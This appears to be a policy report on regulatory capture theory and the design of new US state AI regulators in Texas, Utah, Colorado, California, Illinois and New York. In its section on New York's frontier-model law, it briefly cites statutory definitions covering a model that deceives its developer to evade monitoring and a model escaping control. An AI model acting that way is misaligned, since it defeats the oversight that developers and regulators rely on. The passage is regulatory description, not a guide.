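# Capture Risk in New State AI Regulators with Broad Ethics Mandates

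## What regulatory capture means and how it is recognised

The Minerals Management Service, the US federal agency that oversaw oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, had to promote drilling as a business and also see that companies drilled safely and without damaging the environment. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, exploded in the Gulf and killed eleven workers. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats the agency as a clear case of a regulator that failed the public while the oil industry largely drove its policy. Strict regulation would have slowed the drilling that the agency also had to promote, and in his account this conflict kept it from regulating firmly.

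Regulatory capture is the usual name for this kind of failure. It has come up again because US states have begun to create bodies that oversee artificial intelligence. New York, for example, has placed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its Department of Financial Services. Some of the new bodies have a broad mandate, meaning that their purpose is stated in general words such as "ethical", "fair" or "in the public interest", and the regulator decides what those words require. AI developers have a great deal of money at stake in those decisions. The decisions also matter to advocacy groups, which do not sell AI but campaign for causes such as civil rights, privacy, labour or AI safety.

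Regulatory capture, in the sense that fits these bodies, is a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and toward an organised interest, caused by that interest's own actions. Drift, a milder idea, is the distance between what a regulator does and what it would do without pressure from organised interests, and it can be toward developers or advocates. Drift need not be harmful. If a company persuades an agency to drop a test that no laboratory can run, the rule has drifted toward the company, but the public may be better off.

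### Three accounts of how it happens

Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, studied seven federal commissions and described capture as part of a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A reform movement angry at an industry gets an agency created, and the young agency is combative. The movement's supporters then turn to other things, while the industry continues to deal with the agency regularly. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, explained that politicians respond to groups that can reward them, and once the movement has faded, the industry is the only such group left.

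Louis Kaplan disputed the diagnosis in Kellenberg, Kaplan and Barrett's *Book Reviews* (1956), replying that critics had accused several commissions of refusing to listen to industry at all. Kaplan was a lawyer at the Federal Power Commission, one of the seven, so he was hardly a neutral reader. Weingast's objection carries more weight. He reasoned that an agency spends more when it serves scattered consumers than when it serves an organised industry, so its budget should show whom Congress meant it to serve. In four of the five areas of regulation he examined, budgets fitted a cycle in which a captured agency can revive when the public takes an interest again. In the fifth, the Food and Drug Administration, no theory fitted. He called the results preliminary, but they suggest that an agency's age alone is poor evidence of capture.

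The economist George Stigler doubted Bernstein's view that agencies begin honestly. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can coerce people and companies cannot, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is usually the least attractive because newcomers arrive to share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. An industry can get these favours in a democracy because each voter loses only a little from any one of them and has little reason to study the matter, while the firms stand to gain a lot.

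Stigler's main evidence came from limits on truck weights, which every state had by the early 1930s. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed with railroads mostly over short distances), and where the roads were better. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected railroads more openly. They allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

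Stigler's statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's alternative explanation that states with long rail hauls may have fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They add that, contrary to the theory, the federal government deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade and also imposed environmental and consumer rules that business fought. Sam Peltzman, a student and later colleague of Stigler's, developed a model in which regulators balance consumers against industry. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he called Stigler's 1971 account of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative".

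The strong version still appears in arguments about AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's thesis to support the view that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. This prediction is based on incentives and may well be right, but it is not evidence that any particular AI regulator has been captured.

Stigler's point about unequal stakes has held up better than the rest of his argument, and Engstrom (2013) describes it as the classic account of capture. The political scientist James Q. Wilson generalised it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He asked whether a policy's benefits fall on a small group or spread across the public, and then asked the same about its costs. The possible combinations of answers give four kinds of politics.

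| Type of politics | Who benefits | Who pays | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A small group | The public at large | Licences that keep newcomers out of a trade |
| Entrepreneurial | The public at large | A small group | Car safety and pollution laws |
| Interest-group | A small group | Another small group | Labour law, with unions facing employers |
| Majoritarian | The public at large | The public at large | Old-age pensions |

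Stigler's theory describes client politics well but Wilson's other three types of politics badly. The technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2010) uses "client politics" as a synonym for capture. A law that makes a handful of AI developers pay for tests that protect everybody is an example of entrepreneurial politics, because some legislator or campaigner has to rouse a public that would not organise by itself. If developers later use the same tests to keep smaller rivals out, the law becomes an example of client politics even though its text is unchanged, because a few firms now benefit while the costs are spread widely. This is close to Bernstein's life cycle, except that Wilson's scheme does not make the shift inevitable.

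### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers find capture almost everywhere and rarely check whether it has occurred. The definition given above is based on theirs, which requires a consistent or repeated shift that the industry intended and acted to get. From it they derive a three-part test, which Carpenter develops in a chapter of the same book.

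Someone who claims that a regulator has been captured must first define the public interest in a way that could be shown to be mistaken. Carpenter and Moss do not require a particular source for this definition. Some people would use what voters and their representatives have repeatedly chosen, and others a cost-benefit analysis. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purposes of laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The claimant must then show that policy moved away from that standard and toward what the interest group wanted. Finally, the claimant must show that the group acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

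The Minerals Management Service shows how hard this test is to meet. A claimant can define the public interest as safe drilling, and the agency clearly fell short of it. The industry's influence over policy is also well documented, although Shapiro's source for it is a report by the Center for Progressive Reform, an organisation that campaigns for stronger regulation. But the agency had orders to promote drilling, so it would have favoured the drillers to some degree even without lobbying. Shapiro accepts that when a legislature writes favours to industry into a mandate, the agency that delivers them is only carrying out a defective law. Anyone investigating capture then has to find out who shaped the mandate in the legislature. Carpenter and Moss think the airline regulator is probably the closest any American case has come to passing the test, but that even there the industry's causal role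 is hard to prove.

A company's liking for a rule therefore does not prove capture. Any rule benefits some people more than others, so a search for winners will always find some. Companies and the public can also want the same thing. In a later article, *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein observed that no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor, so the agency's idea of the public interest and the firm's business interest tend to converge. He thought the line between regulating an industry and promoting it could disappear where the technology was new and changing fast, a description that fits AI. Companies also sometimes come to like a rule after the fact. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton dust standard once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and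 Moss answer that inertia or broad public support would explain the same silence. An AI developer that already publishes safety reports might support a law requiring them for any of these reasons.

Shapiro would require less evidence. When an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, he would presume capture and let the agency or the firms rebut the presumption. He reasons that most protective statutes require as much protection as is reasonable, so an agency that keeps choosing the industry's option should have to explain why. There is a good practical case for this, since lobbying often leaves few records, and Carpenter and Moss admit that their own test will miss some real cases. But the presumption depends on a statute with a clear protective aim. Under a law that requires a regulator to keep AI "ethical" while also encouraging innovation, an industry-friendly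 decision may be permitted. The same vagueness weakens the first part of Carpenter and Moss's stricter test, because the statute provides little to measure a shift against. A run of industry-friendly decisions is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a finding of capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry pressure makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or if a new agency and policy replaced the existing ones. They suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The remedy depends on the degree, since abolishing a weakly captured agency would leave the public worse off. They also distinguish the capture that worried Stigler, in which firms obtain rules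 that shut out competitors, from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced.

### Whether advocates can capture a regulator

Most of this literature is about capture by industry, partly because companies have more money, a direct financial stake, and much of the information a regulator needs. Also, on Shapiro's view of protective statutes, a group that demands more protection is pushing the agency toward its legal purpose, so it would be a category mistake to speak of capture by a civil rights or safety organisation.

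The founders of capture theory did not strictly limit capture to regulated industries. Stigler wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state, and one of his examples was building unions that used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials. Carpenter and Moss call "regulated industry" a convenient shorthand in their definition. They note that unions or activists may value safety or the environment more than the public does, and can bend regulation to match their priorities.

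The disagreement is over whether an advocacy group can represent the public. Sometimes one comes close. But AI advocacy groups want different things, and a regulator that adopted all of one group's priorities could be more cautious than the public would choose, which could raise prices or keep useful products off the market. None of the three parts of the test depends on who is influencing the regulator. Under the even-handed usage, "capture" can therefore apply to any organised interest, and the standard of proof is the same for developers and campaign groups. This does not assume that the two are equally likely to capture a regulator.

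Another reason to hold both sides to one standard is that "capture" is an accusation as well as a description. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* reports that scholars have not found an objective way to identify it. A company or advocacy group that has lost a rulemaking has an obvious incentive to use the word.

### How a state regulator makes and enforces rules

A state legislature creates a regulator through an enabling statute, which sets the agency's purpose and powers. The agency's discretion is the range of decisions the statute leaves open. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers regulation "in law or application", so a shift away from the public interest can begin in the statute itself, before the agency has hired anyone.

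The agency then turns general duties into specific ones through rulemaking. It might decide what a developer's safety report must contain and when it is due. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. State procedure acts follow the same outline, with their own deadlines and hearings. The agency does not have to accept the comments. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Still, the procedure leaves a record, so anyone can compare the draft with the final rule to see whose requests the agency granted. This helps with the second part of the test, but it does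 not show what the agency would have done anyway.

Enforcement is less visible than rulemaking. Some statutes let the agency investigate and impose fines. Others leave this to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, who is elected in most states and can sue companies in the state's name. A company or an advocacy group may therefore win over the office that writes the rules and still face a prosecutor with different ambitions. Both offices spend much of their time deciding which cases not to bring, and those decisions seldom produce a public document. Corrosive capture could therefore weaken enforcement for years while the published rules stayed as strict as before.

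## Which state AI bodies exist and what powers they have

None of the main state AI bodies quite combines a broad ethics mandate with the power to bind companies, which is the combination people usually assume when they worry about such mandates. The Texas legislature created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council to ensure that AI systems are "ethical" and developed in the public's best interest, but the council may not adopt binding rules. The bodies that can bind companies mostly deal with narrower subjects, such as safety incidents at the largest AI developers, or notices to people whom an automated system has turned down for a job or a loan.

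The table covers seven bodies in six states. The legislatures of New York, Texas and Utah each created one specifically for AI. The other four are existing offices that have taken on AI duties.

| Body | Purpose in the law's key words | Who appoints the head | Binding rules | Who enforces | Money | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | "implementation of this article", which covers frontier models | Not specified; the office reports to the superintendent | Yes, under that article | Attorney general; the office for missing filings | Charges on large frontier developers | None |
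| Texas: Artificial Intelligence Council | "ethical and developed in the public's best interest" | Governor chooses the chair | No | The council has no enforcement power | No source named in its chapter | None |
| Utah: Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | "encourage responsible deployment" | Executive director of the Department of Commerce | Only for its learning laboratory | Division of Consumer Protection, for AI disclosure law | No appropriation in its 2024 or 2026 acts | 1 July 2027 |
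| Colorado: attorney general | "clarify and implement" duties of disclosure, correction and review | Voters | Yes, with rules required on two subjects | Attorney general | State appropriation | None for the act as a whole |
| California: Office of Emergency Services | Receives frontier developers' incident reports and risk summaries | Governor | Only to recognise equivalent federal standards | Attorney general | State budget | None |
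| California: Privacy Protection Agency | Protects privacy rights, including rights over automated decisions | Governor chooses the board's chair | Yes | The agency and the attorney general | State general fund | None |
| Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No purpose clause; the act covers "catastrophic risk" from frontier models | Governor | No rulemaking section in the act | Attorney general; the agency for missing filings | Fees from large frontier developers | None |

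One council is weak evidence for a general rule about where legislators put ethical language, and the pattern has exceptions. California's privacy agency makes binding rules on automated decisions under a short, broadly worded instruction. New York's office covers a narrow subject but has an open-ended power to request more information. Utah's office makes few rules, but it can join other agencies in temporarily exempting a company from a state law.

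### The Texas council

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, the chapter that created the council, took effect on 1 January 2026 and lists eleven purposes. The council must ensure that AI is ethical, but it must also find laws that "impede innovation" and recommend reforms. It must look for threats to public safety and individual freedom, and for tools that technology companies use to censor competitors or users. The chapter neither defines "ethical" nor ranks these purposes, so the council could spend its first years almost entirely on deregulation, or almost entirely on ethics, and stay within its mandate.

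Another of the council's purposes is to evaluate "potential instances of regulatory capture". The chapter's two examples are undue influence by technology companies and disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators. Both concern industry, and the second is close to Stigler's worry that large firms use regulation to keep newcomers out. The wording does not exclude capture by an advocacy group, but it does not suggest that the council look for it.

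The governor appoints three of the seven members and picks the chair, while the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the house appoint two each. Members serve staggered four-year terms, must live in Texas, and must know about at least one of seven listed fields, which include AI systems, ethics, and market fairness. The chapter has no rule on members' ties to AI companies, although general state ethics law may apply to them.

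The Texas council may hire staff, train state agencies and local governments, and report to the legislature on matters such as the ethical implications of AI or whether AI systems comply with state law. It may not issue binding rules or guidance, or override a state agency. The attorney general enforces the state's separate restrictions on AI uses.

An interest group that won over the council would therefore gain influence over its advice. That influence could be valuable, since a recommendation to repeal an inconvenient law carries more weight from an official body than from a company's lobbyist. But legislators would have to act on the recommendation, and anyone alleging capture would have to show both that the group shaped the advice and that the advice changed the law.

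### Utah's office

Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), Utah's AI office runs a "learning laboratory", a programme that studies AI's risks and benefits and tries out possible regulation. The office must consult businesses and other interested parties about regulatory proposals, and each year it must report its findings and recommended legislation to a committee of legislators.

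The office's most important power is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract among a company, the office and whichever agency administers the relevant law. The agreement can let the company use an AI system despite a state law or rule that would otherwise restrict it, lower fines, or give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to test the system responsibly, and that the possible benefits to consumers "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement. It also needs a plan for monitoring those risks, and the test must be suitably limited in size and length.

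An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office can extend it twice by up to twelve months each time, so a company could operate under relaxed rules for three years. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The company must still follow every law that the agreement does not expressly waive.

This arrangement is the closest in the table to what Wilson called client politics, since one applicant gets the exemption and its customers share any added risk. The office cannot waive another agency's law without that agency's signature, which is a real check. But the phrase "may outweigh" leaves the decision almost wholly to judgment. None of this is evidence that the office has favoured anyone, and a temporary exemption can be a sensible way to learn whether an old rule makes sense for a new product.

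The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) revised the scheme. It changed the aim from encouraging AI "development" to encouraging "responsible deployment", which sounds more cautious, and raised the number of possible extensions from one to two. It also removed rules on application fees and on criteria for accepting or rejecting participants from the list of rules the office must write, though another provision still refers to criteria and procedures set by rule. The office must now tell legislators each year about every agreement it has signed.

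Utah's AI office cannot write general rules for AI companies. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025) gave the power to make and enforce rules on AI disclosures to the state's Division of Consumer Protection. The office also has little financial independence. Neither the Utah Legislature's 2024 act creating it nor the 2026 amendments appropriated any money, so it presumably relies on the Department of Commerce's budget. The chapter of state law governing the office expires on 1 July 2027 under the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), and the 2026 amendments did not change that date.

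### Rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California

Colorado has no AI agency. Its attorney general writes the rules and also enforces them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's earlier AI law in May 2026, covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person. Such decisions fall into seven fields:

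- education
- employment
- housing
- financial services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services

Colorado's act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what a company must tell a person within thirty days of a decision that went against them, and on how people can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Before 2030, the attorney general must first give a company sixty days to cure a violation where a cure is possible, according to the act's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The legislature's staff analysis of the bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) describes an exception for companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly.

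This task is narrow compared with an instruction to keep AI ethical, but it can still leave a good deal to discretion. A company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An output counts as materially influencing a decision only if, among other things, it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one. An employer that screens thousands of applicants will want both phrases read leniently, while a civil rights group will want them read strictly.

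The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft extends obligations to "midstream" developers and sets detailed standards for what counts as material influence and meaningful human review. The standard for material influence matters most, because it determines which systems the act covers. The legislature's two instructions to write rules do not mention that definition, although the office would find it hard to explain what a company must disclose after a decision without some view of which decisions the act covers.

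The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) also covers a second law, on chatbot safety, which does not require any rules. The law requires chatbot operators to file an annual report, including any further metrics the attorney general decides are necessary. The attorney general's office explains on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page that rules would make the companies' obligations clear. This is an ordinary use of discretion and not by itself a sign of drift. The same page sets out a fairly open process, with informal comments until July, a revised draft in September, a hearing on 26 October and a promise to post written comments online.

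California's nearest equivalent is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created by ballot measure in 2020. The governor appoints the chair and one other member of its five-member board, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. A single sentence in the state's privacy statute requires the agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about and opt out of automated decision-making. The statute leaves the agency to define the technology. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the parts on using automated systems for significant decisions.

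This agency is the clearest exception to the pattern of bodies with broad mandates but no power. Its mandate is narrower, since "privacy" is a more definite aim than "ethics" and the agency's rules cover only personal information. But the agency itself wrote the binding definitions of what an automated decision is, how much human involvement takes a system outside the rules, and which decisions count as significant. California's Civil Rights Council, a separate body, has also applied the state's employment discrimination rules to automated hiring systems since October 2025.

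### Frontier-model laws in California and Illinois

Colorado's rules concern the use of AI in everyday decisions. A separate group of state laws covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a template that California adopted first, followed by New York and Illinois. Under this template, the largest developers publish their own plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to a state office, and the attorney general can sue them if they break the law.

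California's version sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Developers normally have fifteen days to report an incident. The office can make a rule recognising a federal reporting standard as equivalent, but it has no general power to write AI safety rules. A developer would therefore gain fairly little by influencing its rulemaking.

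Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. At the ceremony, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated AI industry, the Springfield Business Journal reports. He offered this accusation of capture as a reason for states to act.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's emergency management agency will administer it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The act contains no rulemaking section, but the agency has discretion to design the forms, decide which federal standards are equivalent, and agree to a developer's proposed timetable for risk summaries. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later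 one.

Unlike its two predecessors, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. An audit gives the agency information beyond the developer's own account, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, so capture can occur in the auditing firm as well as in the agency.

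### New York's law

New York's version goes furthest in giving a state office its own powers. The amended Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (New York State Senate, 2026) became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It describes the office in one sentence, as part of the Department of Financial Services, reporting to the superintendent and implementing the article of law on frontier models. The name DIGIT and the word "ethical" do not appear.

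The article is narrow and does not cover bias in hiring or addictive chatbots. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model's escape from control, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

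Large developers write and publish their own frontier AI frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce these risks. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework. The office does not set the safety thresholds, so a developer has no need to capture it to get lenient ones. But a developer can protect itself from being sued by promising less, as long as its framework still covers the required topics "in detail".

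#### Incident reports and risk summaries

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first technical judgment about whether the increase is "material". If the developer decides it is not, the office can question that judgment only if it learns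 of the event another way, such as a report from a member of the public.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using frontier models inside the company. These are due every three months unless the office agrees to a developer's written request for "another reasonable schedule". A company may have good reason to report when it finishes testing a model instead of at the end of a quarter. But the developer and the office negotiate each request privately, and the developer knows far more about when the risks will arise. If the office agreed to yearly summaries, it would lack information during the months when new models appeared.

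#### Confidentiality and enforcement

The act exempts incident reports from New York's public-records law, and they remain exempt when the office passes them to another agency. It also exempts summaries of risks from internal use, but the exemption cites the section on published frameworks, while the duty to send the summaries is in the next section. This looks like a drafting error, and the act separately calls for a confidential channel for the summaries, but someone requesting them could argue that they are not exempt. The act does not expressly exempt the letters in which a developer proposes a schedule.

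Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a report might describe a security hole that attackers could use. But it also makes the office hard to judge from outside, because the public would probably not know if the office received a worrying report and did nothing.

The act makes this more serious because developers send their incident reports only to the office, which must "consider" forwarding them to the attorney general "as appropriate". The attorney general can seek the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, but the Illinois attorney general receives incident reports directly. A New York developer that persuaded the office not to forward a report could avoid a lawsuit, unless the attorney general learned of the incident another way. The office's own penalties are small. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement of its identity and ownership, and it can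 collect unpaid charges.

#### Rulemaking and the annual report

The office may adopt rules to implement the article "as needed". It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. The act gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. Developers could object that "consider" is weaker than "adopt", but the office's general rulemaking power makes that argument doubtful.

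This is the broadest delegation in the New York law, and an advocacy group could use it to ask for much more disclosure than the act requires. But it covers only information, and the act does not let the office license models, block a release or order a developer to make a model safer.

The office may also designate a federal standard for incident reporting, which developers can follow to satisfy the state's reporting duty. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the office must withdraw the designation if that stops being true. Developers also have a direct stake in what the office judges "substantially equivalent", especially if the federal government adopts a weaker regime that they would prefer to follow everywhere.

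From 1 January 2028 the office must send an annual report to the governor, the legislature's leaders and the senior members of two committees. The report will contain anonymised figures on the incidents the office reviewed, other information the office considers relevant, and any recommended changes to the law. The act does not require the office to publish it. The office can use its recommendations to seek wider powers or to propose dropping a duty that developers dislike, and legislators will have few other official sources to check its reasons against.

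### DIGIT's task and the governor's plan

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul presented DIGIT as a central authority for digital safety, but the frontier-model law it will implement is much narrower. The law gives the office no power over children's use of social media, online fraud or AI-generated sexual images, which the public might reasonably expect such an authority to handle.

The governor or the superintendent could give the office other work, such as advising state agencies or helping the Department of Financial Services supervise AI use by the banks and insurers it already regulates. But the office would need authority from another statute to write binding rules on other subjects, such as children's chatbots. The broader role described for the office is a political plan that a later governor could drop without changing the law.

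The mismatch between the governor's plan and the narrower statute could put the office under pressure from both sides. Online safety campaigners can cite the plan when they ask the office to act, and developers can cite the statute when they ask it not to. The office could respond to both by following the statute alone. But if it wants the larger role, its annual recommendations to the legislature are an obvious place to ask for it, so both groups will have reason to influence them.

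## Why a vague mandate leaves room for pressure

In 1975 the New York legislature restricted smoking in a list of places that included libraries, museums and theatres. Eleven years later the Public Health Council, a state agency, issued rules for many indoor areas the legislature had left out, including larger restaurants. Bitzer (2004), in *Deciding to Delegate*, recounts that the council relied on its general power to deal with "any matters affecting" public health. People who wanted stricter limits got them from the council instead of the legislature, and opponents soon argued that the council had exceeded its powers.

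When a legislature writes a law in general terms, it leaves decisions for an agency to make later, and groups that lost in the legislature can try again there. Even a word as plain as "foot" can be disputed. Connecticut law defined podiatry as the treatment of foot ailments, and in 1988 the state's podiatry board ruled that the foot included the ankle. The state medical society, whose members presumably wanted to treat those patients themselves, challenged the ruling in court. Terms like "ethical" and "in the public interest" leave much more room for dispute.

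### Why legislators write vague laws

Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) compares Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Writing detailed policy takes time and expertise, and bargaining among members adds work to even the simplest bill. Delegating to an agency instead creates the risk that officials will pursue their own aims. In their theory, legislators pick whichever option does more for their re-election, which need not be the one that produces better policy.

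Uncertainty makes delegation more attractive. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. Legislators did not have to identify the technology themselves, and the standard could change as technology improved. Legislators writing AI laws have at least as good a reason to delegate, since a safety test that is informative this year may be useless in two years.

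Vague words also help a bill pass. Bitzer lists political compromise among the reasons legislators leave policy to agencies. A phrase such as "commercially reasonable" in Colorado's law can attract votes from members who expect a strict reading and members who expect a lenient one. Because these members have not agreed on the policy, the regulator is left to settle the dispute.

A vague mandate also lets legislators avoid blame. Bitzer describes a game in which they avoid responsibility for a policy and then criticise the agency for failing to carry out a vague law. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that airline safety suits this approach because legislators get little credit when planes land safely and a lot of scrutiny when one crashes. Voters are unlikely to notice. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Laws, Bureaucratic Autonomy, and the Comparative Study of Delegation*, observe that few citizens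 have ever read even a small part of a law. A voter may hear that the state now requires ethical AI and never learn that nobody has decided what that means, but AI companies employ lawyers who will notice.

Delegation with a specific mandate, though, can protect a decision from pressure. For about a dozen years after 1976 the United States closed no military bases, largely because members of Congress fought to keep the bases in their own districts. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission, whose list of closures it could only accept or reject as a whole. The commission recommended closing eighty-six bases, and a motion to block the list failed overwhelmingly in the House. Congress had delegated a politically painful choice, but it had set a definite task and a financial test that every closure had to meet.

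### Evidence from state laws

Most of this theory is about Congress, which is full-time, well paid and well staffed, whereas many state legislatures are part-time, with low pay and few staff. *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States* (Boushey and McGrath 2016) gives the example of Texas, where the legislature meets every other year for at most 140 days and pays its members a few thousand dollars a year. Boushey and McGrath expect such legislatures to have especially strong reasons to set general goals and leave the details to expert agencies.

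Huber and Shipan tested a similar idea on the text of state laws. According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of student notes on their book, they predicted that legislators would write tighter laws when they disagree with the agency's aims and when they have the capacity to write in detail. They also predicted looser laws when the two chambers disagree with each other, or when legislators can control the agency by means other than the statute.

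*The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems* (Huber and Shipan, 2002) describes data on all the bills affecting Medicaid recipients that states enacted over a two-year period. (Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which the states run under federal rules.) The measure was the number of words, on the theory that a longer law leaves an agency less room. Bitzer reports the results for forty-eight states, which Huber, Shipan and Madelaine Pfahler first published in 2001. Laws restricted agencies more where one party held both chambers and the other held the governorship, and also where legislators earned more. Agency professionalism, measured mainly by pay, made no statistically significant difference.

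Counting words is a crude way to measure discretion. Bitzer objects that the study covers one subject over two years, and that the count can miss which passages delegate authority. The Texas AI council's eleven undefined purposes, for example, make its law longer than a law with one, but they also give the council more to choose from.

Bitzer's own study is a useful check because he read the language of the laws instead of counting words. He sorted the text of welfare laws that sixteen states enacted from 1998 to 2000 by whether it granted discretion, withheld it or constrained the agency. He expected professional legislatures to delegate more because they could monitor their agencies more closely, but he found that they delegated less. His result agrees with Huber and Shipan's on legislative capacity, despite the different measure.

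Boushey and McGrath collected about 291,000 rules that state agencies proposed between 1990 and 2010 and used the gap between the salaries of senior executive officials and legislators as a proxy for the gap in expertise. Within a given state, each extra $1,000 in the salary gap was associated with slightly more than one additional proposed rule a year. In Louisiana, where the gap ranged from about $46,000 to $97,000, that implies almost sixty more rules a year at the top of the range than at the bottom. But the number of rules does not measure how much freedom an agency had in writing them. Boushey and McGrath also concede that they cannot tell whether the association arises because weaker legislatures delegate more or because confident agencies act more on their own.

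Federal evidence supports the results on party conflict. Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 important federal laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress delegated less, and attached more constraints, when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. State courts may matter too. In *Legislatures, Courts, and Statutory Control of the Bureaucracy across the U.S. States*, McGrath (2013) found that legislatures added the most words to their Medicaid laws when the chance of a court intervening on their behalf was moderate.

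None of this predicts the AI laws especially well. One party held the governorship and both chambers in all six states described above when they passed their AI laws, so party conflict cannot explain the differences among them. Texas, which has a part-time legislature, would be expected to delegate generously. It wrote the vaguest mandate of the six but did not give its council the power to make binding rules. That may be a sensible way to use general language, since the council can explore what "ethical" should mean without imposing its answer on anyone.

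### The contest after the law passes

Scholars disagree about how much control legislators keep once they have delegated. Critics of broad delegation, most prominently the political scientist Theodore Lowi, thought it amounted to abdication, after which organised interests grew close to the officials who were supposed to regulate them. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast replied in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can steer an agency through its procedures. A law can require the agency to notify and consult particular groups and to consider particular evidence. Legislators can use those requirements to favour the groups that supported the law, a tactic known as stacking the deck. The Utah AI office's duty to consult businesses is this general kind of requirement.

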